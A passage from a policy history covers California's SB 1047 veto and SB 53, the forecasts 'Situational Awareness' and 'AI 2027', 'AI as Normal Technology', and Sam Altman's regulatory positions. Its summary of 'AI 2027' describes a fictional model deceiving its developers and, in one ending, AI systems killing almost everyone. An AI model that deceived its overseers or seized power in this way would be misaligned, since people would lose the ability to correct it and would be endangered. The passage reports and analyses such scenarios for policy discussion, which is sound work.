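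Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings resembles Ng's argument, but the idea may not have come from Ng. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), an August letter from a coalition of opponents, also objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Li had also criticized the bill's thresholds, calling them arbitrary, but she feared that the law would one day cover too many models, while Newsom thought it covered too few.

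The demand for evidence is closer to Lofgren's position. After the veto, she said her letters had asked for a framework "based on empirical data" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024).

Newsom's wording is closest to that of Amodei's letter, which had cautiously favoured the bill. Amodei told Newsom that strategies for reducing risk were "in a state of rapid evolution" and recommended "very adaptable" regulation. Newsom wrote that strategies for dealing with catastrophic harm "are rapidly evolving" and that "adaptability is critical". Both ideas were common in debates about AI, so the similarity suggests but does not prove that Newsom's staff drew on the letter. If they did, they used its reservations to support the opposite conclusion.

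The message does not mention open-source AI, the main subject of Li's and Ng's articles. But twelve days earlier, at a technology conference in San Francisco, Newsom had said he was worried about the bill's chilling effect on open source. He had clearly heard the argument, though it could have come from many people besides Li and Ng.

### The expert group and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he also announced a group of experts who would propose new safeguards. Fortune (2024) reported that Li would lead it. Her co-leaders were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment. Li's article made her a convenient choice for a governor who had just vetoed the bill, but she would have been an obvious candidate anyway, because in 2023 Newsom had already ordered a formal partnership with Stanford and Berkeley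 on generative AI.

The group published a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June. The report endorsed no bill, but said evidence of severe risks had grown, and drew lessons from industries such as tobacco, where companies had hidden what they knew about their products' harms. Wiener had introduced SB 53 early that year as a bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, three weeks after the final report, he added requirements to publish safety protocols and report incidents. The amended bill did not make developers liable for harm caused by their models. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that Wiener announced this change with the words "No liability". Newsom signed the final version on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

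| Subject | The expert group's advice, June 2025 | SB 53 as signed | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Make companies disclose more about their safety practices and testing | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, and risk assessments for new models | Close |
| Incidents | Create a system for reporting harmful events to the government | Report critical incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Close, except the deadlines |
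| Whistleblowers | Protect people who report dangers, even if no law has been broken | Protects employees who work on the most serious risks | Partial |
| Outside assessment | Encourage independent testing and give testers legal protection | Companies must say how far they used outside assessors, but need not use any | Weak |
| Thresholds | Combine computing power with other measures and update them; be wary of thresholds based on a developer's size | Keeps 10²⁶ operations and adds revenue; the state reviews the definitions every year | Partial |

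The timing and the matches support Wiener's account. His office said that his new bill "enacts recommendations" of the group (from Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*). But SB 1047 had already included published protocols, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Newsom's own expert group had therefore endorsed parts of a bill he had vetoed, which made it harder for him to reject them again.

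SB 53 also comes close to what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. The company wanted developers to publish a safety protocol whose content the state would not dictate. Before any harm occurred, the state would mainly enforce honesty about the protocol. Both the proposal and SB 53 give developers 15 days to report incidents. Wiener's staff could have taken that limit from Anthropic or from the European Union's AI Act, which sets the same general limit for serious incidents.

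SB 53 omits the third part of Anthropic's proposal, liability after a catastrophe for companies with poor protocols. Amodei had warned Newsom that with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak practices and face little more than public disapproval. The law does add fines of up to $1 million per violation, but that is small for a company with over $500 million in revenue.

### What best explains the veto and the later law

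The law Newsom signed in 2025 is the best evidence of what he had objected to in 2024. Like SB 1047, it used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and applied regardless of where people used a model, though he had criticised both features in his veto message. His experts had since found computing power acceptable as one measure among several, which may have changed his mind about the threshold. But the provisions left out were mainly those that would have cost companies the most: the duty of reasonable care, the shutdown requirement, compulsory audits and the larger penalties. This suggests that in 2024 he was more concerned about burdening the industry than he admitted in the message.

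Newsom's own politics therefore explain the veto best. He boasted in his veto message that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and many people expected him to run for president. National Democrats were asking for a veto, so he could side with the industry without seeming to break with his party. He may also have sincerely thought the bill premature. Private lobbying probably mattered too, but no public record shows what companies and investors told him in person. A governor in his position would have worried about their reaction even if they hadn't lobbied him.

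The articles had a smaller effect. Li's gave Democrats a respected academic to cite, which made their opposition look less like a favour to investors. Lofgren's letter shows that they would probably have opposed the bill without Li's article and cited someone else. When eminent researchers disagree in public, politicians can find one who supports either decision. Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported the bill and had at least as much scientific standing as Li, but it still failed.

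The expert group's report is a better explanation for SB 53. It came out just before the amendments that gave the law its main duties, and Wiener had good reason to follow it because Newsom had commissioned it. It also helped that Anthropic endorsed SB 53 without the reservations it had about SB 1047 the year before, and that several companies that had fought the earlier bill opposed SB 53 less strongly or not at all. Li influenced California's law more through that report than through her article, and in the report she supported several measures from the bill she had helped to defeat.

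## Two forecasts by former OpenAI staff: "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027"

The researchers who argued over SB 1047 disagreed partly about how soon AI could become dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, who both left OpenAI in April 2024, made forecasts with specific dates. Aschenbrenner published the essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024, and Kokotajlo and four co-authors published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. In both, AI takes over the work of AI researchers by about 2027, and superintelligence follows soon afterwards. Both had readers close to the White House, but the evidence that either one changed a decision is weak.

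### How Aschenbrenner gets to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI fired him for leaking internal information. He says he had shared an ordinary planning document with outside researchers, and was really fired for a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI denies that the memo was the reason. His essay is 165 pages long and has about 50,000 words, according to Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024).

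In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner measures progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing used to train a model with improvements in algorithms. If a better algorithm gets the same result with a tenth of the computing, he counts that as tenfold growth. He estimates that training compute and algorithms each roughly triple effective compute every year.

Between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude. Aschenbrenner compared the improvement in the models to going from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. He expected effective compute to grow by another three to six orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, with a best guess of five. At that rate, if GPT-4 took three months to train, a leading lab in 2027 could train an equally good model in about a minute.

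| Growth in effective compute by 2027 | Multiple | Time to train a GPT-4-level model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 factors of ten (his low estimate) | 1,000 | about 2 hours |
| 4 factors of ten (both trends for four years) | 10,000 | 13 minutes |
| 5 factors of ten (his best guess) | 100,000 | 1.3 minutes |
| 6 factors of ten (his high estimate) | 1,000,000 | 8 seconds |

At Aschenbrenner's trend rates, effective compute grows by only four factors of ten in four years, so his best guess needs either faster growth or an earlier starting date. Counting from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, would make up the difference. Predicting ability from compute is harder. Aschenbrenner assumes that a similar increase in effective compute would bring a similar jump in ability, this time to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system that could fully do the job of an AI researcher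 or engineer.

He also expected gains from what he called "unhobbling", removing the limits that keep a model from using its abilities. Models in mid-2024 could reason for the equivalent of a few minutes of human thought. He suggested that a little reinforcement learning might teach them to plan and correct their own errors, and so to work for the equivalent of months. This was one of his better predictions. Three months later OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

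The second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, quantifies I. J. Good's 1965 argument. A company with AGI could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million researchers, compared with a few hundred at a leading lab in 2024. Aschenbrenner accepts that this would not make research a million times faster, because the automated researchers would need computing power for their experiments. He assumes research would speed up tenfold, which would fit a decade of algorithmic progress, or another five orders of magnitude, into a year.

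Most of the forecast depends on that tenfold figure. Aschenbrenner supports it with colleagues' opinions and with reasons such as fewer bugs and better-chosen experiments. He also reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who asked why tens of thousands of academic researchers contribute so little to progress at the frontier labs if extra research effort is so valuable. Academics may contribute little because they lack the labs' computing power, but that would also suggest that extra researchers add little without it.

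In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of a year or more in superintelligence, or possibly only months, would be as decisive as American technology was against Iraq in 1991. He argues that China could catch up by building power stations faster and stealing American research. In the security chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he estimates that export controls might triple the cost of computing for Chinese labs, while stolen algorithms could be worth ten to a hundred times more computing. He also wants the lead for safety, because a country that was two years ahead, rather than two months, could stop for six months to fix a dangerous system. He considers a treaty with China "fanciful" because either side could gain too much by breaking it.

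Aschenbrenner concludes in *The Project* that the American government will take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. It need not nationalise the labs, which might merge more or less voluntarily under defence contracts, with a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He calls this mainly a prediction, though he also thinks it is the only sane option and that an early start would be better. He retells the slow start of the American atomic bomb programme, and says early warnings achieved little until the evidence became overwhelming. He expects a similar delay with AI, until a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies makes Washington act.

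### The scenario "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo wrote internal reports at OpenAI about how the race to AGI might unfold, and left because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). He now leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit. It later estimated that a six-week delay in Anthropic's training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days.

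*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an imaginary company called OpenBrain almost month by month. In early 2026 its AI assistants make its algorithmic research 50% faster. China steals one of its models in February 2027. By March OpenBrain has an AI that programs better than any person, and runs 200,000 copies of it. They do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up thirtyfold, but research becomes only four times faster because experiments still need computing power. By September a better model has made research fifty times faster, so a year's progress takes about a week.

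OpenBrain then finds evidence that its newest model is deceiving it, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to slow down. In one ending, they keep racing against China, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone. In the other, they stop using the suspect model and build safer ones, but a few people gain enormous power. As in Aschenbrenner's essay, the pace of AI progress depends on how much automated researchers can achieve with limited computing power. The scenario's multiplier of fifty is even harder to test than his multiplier of ten.

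Kokotajlo had a good record as a forecaster. In 2021 he predicted broad export controls on AI chips and training runs costing $100 million, though he and his colleagues acknowledge that he got many other things wrong. His co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they accepted that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one because it gives people something specific to discuss. The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the group began writing, but by publication he had moved that median to 2028.

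### Who read the forecasts, and what followed

Fortune reported in 2025 that policymakers and national security officials had circulated Aschenbrenner's essay, but named none of them. The best-known reader is Ivanka Trump, who called it "an excellent and important read" on social media in September 2024, before the presidential election. She had advised her father in his first term but took no post in his second, and nobody has connected her recommendation to a decision. Aschenbrenner also discussed the essay in September 2024 at a public seminar, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024) announced.

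In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for their suppliers under defence rules. The proposal resembles the partnership between government and industry that Aschenbrenner had described five months earlier.

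The essay may well have influenced the commission, but others had raised the idea before Aschenbrenner. The economist Samuel Hammond had called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in *Politico* in May 2023. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure such a project, says the idea entered the mainstream with Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto", but that people in Silicon Valley had already discussed it for years. The commission's recommendation called for a race but, unlike the essay, did not mention using the lead to make AI safe.

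Congress did not create the programme. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which the White House compared to the Manhattan Project but which was meant to use AI for science at the national laboratories. The defence act of December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AGI. Neither measure put the government in charge of frontier development.

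Vice President J. D. Vance is the most senior official known to have read either text. The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Six days later he published an interview with Vance, who said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on". Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI threatened to escape control. Vance replied that he did not know, because China might not pause too.

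"AI 2027" gives its committee the same dilemma and presents the ending in which the committee keeps racing as a warning. Vance seems to have remembered the dilemma better than the warning, and no slowdown followed. The July 2025 Action Plan did fund research on understanding and controlling AI, but the White House had begun collecting comments for it in February, before "AI 2027" appeared.

### What Aschenbrenner wanted and what the government did

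| Subject | Aschenbrenner's position, June 2024 | Situation in late 2026 | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab security | Isolated, guarded data centres and strict vetting, with help from intelligence agencies | More official help and stronger company security, but nothing close to his full list | Partial |
| Chip exports | Approved of controls, but thought secrets mattered more | Controls loosened in 2025, then tightened in some respects | Mixed |
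| Energy | More natural gas, faster permits, data centres at home | Faster permits and many new gas plants, but also a huge data-centre site in Abu Dhabi | Close, except abroad |
| State control | Expected a government-led project by 2027 or 2028 | Private development, with official tests before release | Weak, but not yet due |

Energy policy is closest to what Aschenbrenner asked for. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he forecast that by about 2030 one training cluster could need 100 gigawatts, more than 20% of American electricity production. He calculated that about 1,200 new gas wells could fuel it, but said climate commitments and slow permits stood in the way. Trump ordered faster permits for data centres in July 2025. By May 2026 American utilities were planning 155 gigawatts of new fossil-fuelled capacity, according to S&P Global's *US doubles down on gas power amid data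 center revolution* (2026). But Trump had campaigned on producing more fossil fuel, and companies were asking for much the same policies as Aschenbrenner. Anthropic, for example, urged the government to lease federal land for data centres and speed up permits for gas, nuclear and geothermal power.

The cases where Aschenbrenner and the administration disagreed are more informative. He compared putting AGI data centres in Middle Eastern autocracies to building nuclear weapons abroad. In May 2025, on a visit to the United Arab Emirates, Trump announced a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. That December he agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China. Chip policy has since tightened again in one respect. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported that a rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power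 to Chinese companies. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a review of his forecasts up to May 2026, finds that his forecasts about computing and energy held up better than those about politics.

President Joe Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 made foreign operations against American AI companies a top intelligence priority. The timing is consistent with the essay having had an influence, but the RAND Corporation had published a detailed study on protecting model weights a few days before the essay, and Aschenbrenner recommended it to readers. His more unusual claim was that labs needed to protect their algorithmic secrets sooner than their weights. RAND later extended its framework to such secrets, which are harder to contain because they are spread across code, messages and people's memories. The essay may have influenced this research, which does not bind any company.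 *Implications of the AI security gap*, which cites Aschenbrenner, judges that AI companies are still far from able to resist attacks by states.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests that the president could go further by using the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to control the supply of chips. That might in effect ban frontier training outside a government project, without nationalising any company.

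So far, the administration has used milder powers and done much less than Aschenbrenner expected. He had named autonomous hacking as one of the demonstrations that might frighten officials in Washington, and in 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model did alarm them. They responded with voluntary testing and a brief use of export controls against Anthropic. He was right that a frightening capability would move officials more than an argument.

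### Doubts about the timeline

Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, made the most detailed early case against Aschenbrenner's dates. He objected that GPT-4 was not like a high-school student, since it surpassed students at some tasks and failed at others that any of them could do. He thought that language models matched patterns without reasoning, and cited a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. He also thought that good training data might run out and that nobody knew how to stop models inventing facts.

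Later results have weakened the objection about reasoning. OpenAI's o3 model scored between 76% and 88% on a version of those puzzles in December 2024, depending on how much computing it used, and AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians could not. Aschenbrenner had conceded that data might run out and stall progress. The labs partly avoided this by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, much as he had guessed.

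Models still invent facts, some far more often than others. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in autumn 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon guessed on 4%.

Kannegieter argues that if AGI is three years away, a government can justify almost anything to get there first, but with ten more years it could work on safety, build trust with rivals and avoid desperate measures. This argument does not depend on what models could do in 2024. Aschenbrenner did write that "the error bars are large", but Kannegieter fairly complains that he gave such cautions less prominence than headlines that sounded certain.

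Aschenbrenner also argued for focusing on this decade. He expected progress to slow in the early 2030s because, in his view, spending on AI cannot grow much faster than the economy for long and companies will run out of easy gains from specialised chips. If AGI has not arrived by then, it may take much longer. If he is right, AGI is more likely to arrive in the late 2020s than a smooth forecast would suggest, but a long delay is also a serious possibility.

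### The charge of feeding a race

*Against Aschenbrenner* rejects his claim that he is only describing what governments will do. It argues that an essay presenting AI as a contest for national survival encourages both sides to treat it as one, which makes the contest more dangerous. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who found that states had failed to remove earlier existential threats because they treated them as dangers to the nation that required military strength, rather than as dangers to humanity.

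Aschenbrenner's main defence is that the United States and China would be rivals in AI without his essay. The United States had restricted chip exports to China in October 2022, well before the essay, and he expected the Chinese government to notice rapid progress in AI whatever anyone wrote. He also believed that only a country with a clear lead could slow down for safety without falling behind.

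But readers can accept the need to race and forget what the lead is for, as the commission's recommendation shows. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who admired the essay and had worked at OpenAI at the same time as Aschenbrenner, told Fortune that people who think America must accelerate AI at all costs to beat China would use the essay, whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them. This is a plausible account of how people in Washington talk about AI, but a much weaker account of what the government has done, since officials have neither started the national project nor consistently tightened controls on China.

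### Aschenbrenner's investment fund

When he published the essay, Aschenbrenner was starting a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, to invest in companies that would benefit from AI. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. According to Fortune, the fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025 and managed more than $1.5 billion by that autumn. Its holdings included chip makers and the power company Vistra, so Aschenbrenner stood to profit if others followed his advice on chips and electricity.

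Some former colleagues accused Aschenbrenner of turning fears about AI into a sales pitch. A former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that Aschenbrenner either no longer took the existential risk seriously or was "arguably being disingenuous". Aschenbrenner's friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that he was backing his beliefs with his own money and gaining credibility in finance by doing so. A spokesperson said Aschenbrenner had put almost all his net worth into the fund.

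The investment makes it more likely that he believed his forecast, but it also gave him a reason to keep others believing it. The fund's returns are weak evidence for the essay's larger claims. They suggest investors had underrated the demand for chips and power, which could be true even if superintelligence is decades away. At least one gain also depended partly on government policy. The fund disclosed options on about $459 million of Intel shares early in 2025, and Intel's share price rose that summer after the federal government bought a stake in the company.

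### "AI as Normal Technology"

Twelve days after "AI 2027" appeared, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published "AI as Normal Technology" through the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They considered AI "normal" in the way that electricity and the internet are, and argued that it would change society over decades, with people remaining in control.

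Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished between inventing a method, building useful products, and the slow process of organisations changing how they work. American factories took almost 40 years to gain much from electricity because they first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Hospitals, banks and courts have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. In a survey Narayanan and Kapoor cited, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of working hours. They also made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections.

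They recommended resilience, which means preparing society to withstand accidents and misuse through stronger defences, incident reporting and rules for each sector. They opposed restricting powerful AI to a few approved developers, as a national AGI project would, because this would concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of them failed.

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo mainly disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor about whether AI must spread through the economy before it can change the world. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo say it need not, because a company could automate AI research internally without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an AI system, however intelligent, gains power only when people deploy it and let it act. Their argument is persuasive for medicine and law but less so for hacking, because an attacker can use AI without the victim's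 permission.

In November 2025 Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the "AI 2027" authors published a list of their shared views in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that existing AI was a normal technology, that a system able to do everything people can do would not be, and that nobody had yet solved alignment. They disagreed mainly about how soon such a system might exist. All five supported transparency and more government expertise, so an official could adopt those measures without deciding who was right about the timing.

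It is difficult to show that officials used Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The July 2025 Action Plan said that slow adoption was holding AI back, especially in large organisations, but economists had been saying so for years. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that the notion of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong", and David Sacks dismissed predictions of a rapid take-off. Neither cited Narayanan and Kapoor. Both already favoured light regulation and used the occasion to repeat their view. The White House also continued to speak of a race for dominance, which is hard to reconcile with the essay.

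### How the forecasts stood in late 2026

Aschenbrenner's most accurate forecasts were about infrastructure and revenue. He expected the largest cluster of 2026 to draw about one gigawatt. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI put the largest operating site at 946 megawatts. He also expected a single big technology company to reach AI revenue of $100 billion a year by about mid-2026. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that rate by July.

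He had also predicted that AI would surpass people with doctorates at raw problem-solving in 2025 or 2026. In mathematics, AI has gone further. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), Understanding AI reported that Levent Alpöge had used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859. A day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, which work on a language that lets computers check proofs, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

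The central forecast, that AI will be able to do an AI researcher's whole job by the end of 2027, is still open. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. But in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. The better model achieved 15% of the human method's gain after thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. Writing code and running experiments have evidently been easier to automate than original research.

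Measurable progress in 2025 went at roughly 65% of the pace in "AI 2027", according to its authors' own grading of their predictions. They had already delayed their forecast dates for fully automated coding by several years. The scenario places China's theft of a model and the arrival of a superhuman programmer in early 2027, so nobody can grade those predictions yet. *Retrospective Book Review*, written after a group spent two and a half months reading Aschenbrenner's essay, similarly says it was early to judge that text, because only 13% of the decade in its subtitle, "The Decade Ahead", had passed.

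Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about how slowly inventions change the economy, so advances in mathematics do not refute them. The evidence on that question is mixed. In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring.

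## Sam Altman's essays and OpenAI's positions on regulation

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo published their forecasts after leaving OpenAI. Sam Altman, who runs the company, was writing about superhuman AI before it existed, and he now helps decide what it asks of governments. His essays have been a fairly good guide to OpenAI's requests for electricity and data centres, but of little use for predicting how it would respond to a particular bill.

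### The 2015 posts

In early 2015, several months before OpenAI was founded, Altman was president of Y Combinator, which funds start-ups. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he said all governments should regulate its development. He thought the United States would need a new agency to do this.

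Altman proposed that companies periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to reveal how they worked. Past a certain point, developers might have to keep their computers off the internet, let outsiders review parts of the code and have a person approve each round of a system's self-improvement. The first superhuman system would have to obey a rule against harming humanity, although he admitted that nobody knew how to build a system that would. He also wanted public money for groups that complied, and a longer-term plan for living alongside superhuman machines.

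Some people feared that regulation would let another country build superhuman AI first. Altman doubted that "a little bit of regulation" could cancel out American companies' head start. He thanked Dario Amodei in particular for reading drafts of the posts.

### "Moore's Law for Everything"

Altman's most detailed proposal is for governments to tax companies and land instead of wages. In "Moore's Law for Everything", Altman (2021) predicted that AI would do more and more of the work people are paid for, pushing the price of many kinds of labour towards zero. Goods would become much cheaper, but most of the wealth would go to people who owned companies or land, and governments that relied on taxing wages would struggle to share it out.

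Altman's proposed "American Equity Fund" would collect 2.5% of the market value of each large company every year, paid in shares, and 2.5% of the value of all privately held land, paid in dollars. It would distribute both to every citizen over 18. Altman estimated that after ten years each of 250 million adults would receive about $13,500 a year. The first column of figures below reconstructs his calculation, and the other two each change one assumption.

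| Step | Altman's assumptions | If values do not double | If the tax cuts values by a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of US companies | $100 trillion | $50 trillion | $100 trillion |
| Value of private land | $60 trillion | $30 trillion | $60 trillion |
| Fall in value caused by the tax | 15% | 15% | 33% |
| Value left to tax | $136 trillion | $68 trillion | $107 trillion |
| Revenue at 2.5% | $3.4 trillion | $1.7 trillion | $2.7 trillion |
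| Payment per adult | $13,600 | $6,800 | $10,700 |

The $3.4 trillion is about as much as the federal government collected in total in 2020. Half the payment depends on companies and land doubling in value within ten years. The 15% fall also looks too small. If land brings in a steady rent and buyers want a 5% return, a permanent 2.5% tax on its value would cut its price by a third.

Altman anticipated several objections to his proposed tax. Companies might move abroad to escape it, so he would apply it according to the share of their revenue that came from America. Voters might keep raising their own payments, so he suggested setting the permitted range of tax rates in the Constitution. To ease the transition, the full rates would apply only once the economy had grown by 50%. He had no answer to a problem he considered larger, that the tax would encourage companies to pay money out to shareholders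 instead of investing it.

Altman discussed the plan with the tax economist William Gale in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* (2022). Gale liked the idea of making everybody an owner and agreed that income tax falls increasingly on labour. But he expected people to avoid the new taxes by moving their wealth into assets such as gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that companies are easier to tax than people because they have a share price, though this applies only to listed companies and does not help with land. He also told the audience to take his technological predictions seriously but not his policy ideas, which he called "probably bad".

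The tax remained a personal proposal. OpenAI did not ask Congress for it, and the company's federal lobbying began only in 2023.

### Licences in Washington and lighter rules in Brussels

In February 2023 Altman published "Planning for AGI and beyond" on OpenAI's website. He argued that the company should release increasingly powerful systems gradually so that society could adapt. He wanted governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale, and thought that at some point independent reviews before training might be important. The pause letter quoted his statement about independent reviews a month later and said that point had come.

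On 16 May Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license the development of AI above a certain level of capability. The agency could take a licence away from a company that broke its safety standards, and independent experts would audit the models. These proposals went further than his 2015 post. Six days later Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international inspectorate for superintelligence, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. They wanted to exempt models below a high threshold from licences and audits.

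OpenAI had already been asking the European Union for lighter rules. In June 2023 TIME published a paper that the company had sent to EU officials the previous September, while they were negotiating the AI Act. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote. It wanted the strictest duties to apply only to risky uses of general-purpose models, not to all such models. In May 2023 Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave.

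As OpenAI had wanted, the European Parliament's text of June 2023 did not treat all general-purpose models as high-risk. Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same, so OpenAI's paper may have made little difference. The final Act of 2024 also placed direct obligations on the makers of general-purpose models, with more for the most powerful models.

### From licences to power stations

In a July 2024 interview with Axios, *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, Altman said both Washington and the states needed to act with more urgency. The same week he wrote an article for *The Washington Post* about a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI. According to GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, he asked for better cybersecurity, investment in infrastructure and new models of global governance. Four weeks later OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047,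 arguing that the federal government should make the rules.

"The Intelligence Age", which Altman published on his website that September, said superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. He warned that without enough chips and energy, AI would become a scarce resource that countries would fight wars over and that mostly rich people would use. He did not discuss how to regulate AI.

OpenAI's requests to the Trump administration followed the same priorities. In March 2025 it asked the White House to free companies from state AI laws if they cooperated voluntarily with federal testers, and to help with energy and data centres. In October it asked the administration to extend the 35% tax credit for chip factories to data centres, servers and electrical equipment for the grid. Its federal lobbying spending grew from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024.

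On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to the Senate again. He now said that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous" for America's lead, and asked for a single, light federal framework. A month later, in "The Gentle Singularity", he wrote that the take-off towards superintelligence had begun and that life would feel less strange than people expected. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) put the essay's readership at nearly 600,000 and summarised its thesis as "AI is all upside". That summary is a little unfair, because Altman also said that researchers must solve alignment and that nobody should control too much of the technology. But he did not mention licences or explain why he had stopped asking for them.

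### The writing of 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI returned to the subject of Altman's 2021 essay with a 13-page paper, which it introduced on its website in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The paper proposed a public wealth fund that AI companies would help to start. The fund would invest in AI and pay the returns to citizens. Fortune (2026) reports that the paper also suggested a four-day week without a pay cut. Tech Policy Press criticized the paper for moving straight from the needs of poor communities to subsidies for the energy that AI companies want. OpenAI called its ideas "early and exploratory", and in August it announced grants to 14 outside projects to develop or challenge them.

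Later that month, in *Our principles* (2026), Altman wrote that key decisions about AI should be democratic and "not just made by AI labs". In his next essay, *Built for broad benefit* (2026), he and Jakub Pachocki called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when safety research needed time to catch up. They also said that AI might be doing a significant share of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They published it on the day OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?*.

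OpenAI also changed its tone on state laws. In July 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, used *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) to praise California, New York and Illinois for moving the country towards a common standard. Sixteen months earlier, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from such laws. Platformer criticised OpenAI's role in Illinois as "a company writing rules to limit its own accountability".

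### Did Altman change his mind?

Altman has given one reason for becoming less cautious. In "Our principles" he recalled that OpenAI had been nervous about releasing GPT-2. He called that worry misplaced, but said it had led to the company's policy of gradual release. By May 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using much stronger models, and no catastrophe had followed. DeepSeek had shown that America's lead was smaller than many had assumed, so someone who accepted regulation in 2015 because the lead was large could reasonably reconsider. On this reading, Altman's renewed interest in slowing development, including his support for pacing later in 2026, would be a response to more dangerous systems.

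But a change of mind cannot explain the events of 2022 and 2023, because OpenAI asked Brussels for lighter rules eight months before Altman asked the Senate for licences. The two requests are compatible if GPT-3 was well below the level at which he wanted licensing to start. That argument cannot justify OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, which covered only models larger than any that existed and did not require a licence. OpenAI objected then that a state should not make such rules, but by the following May Altman opposed federal approval as well.

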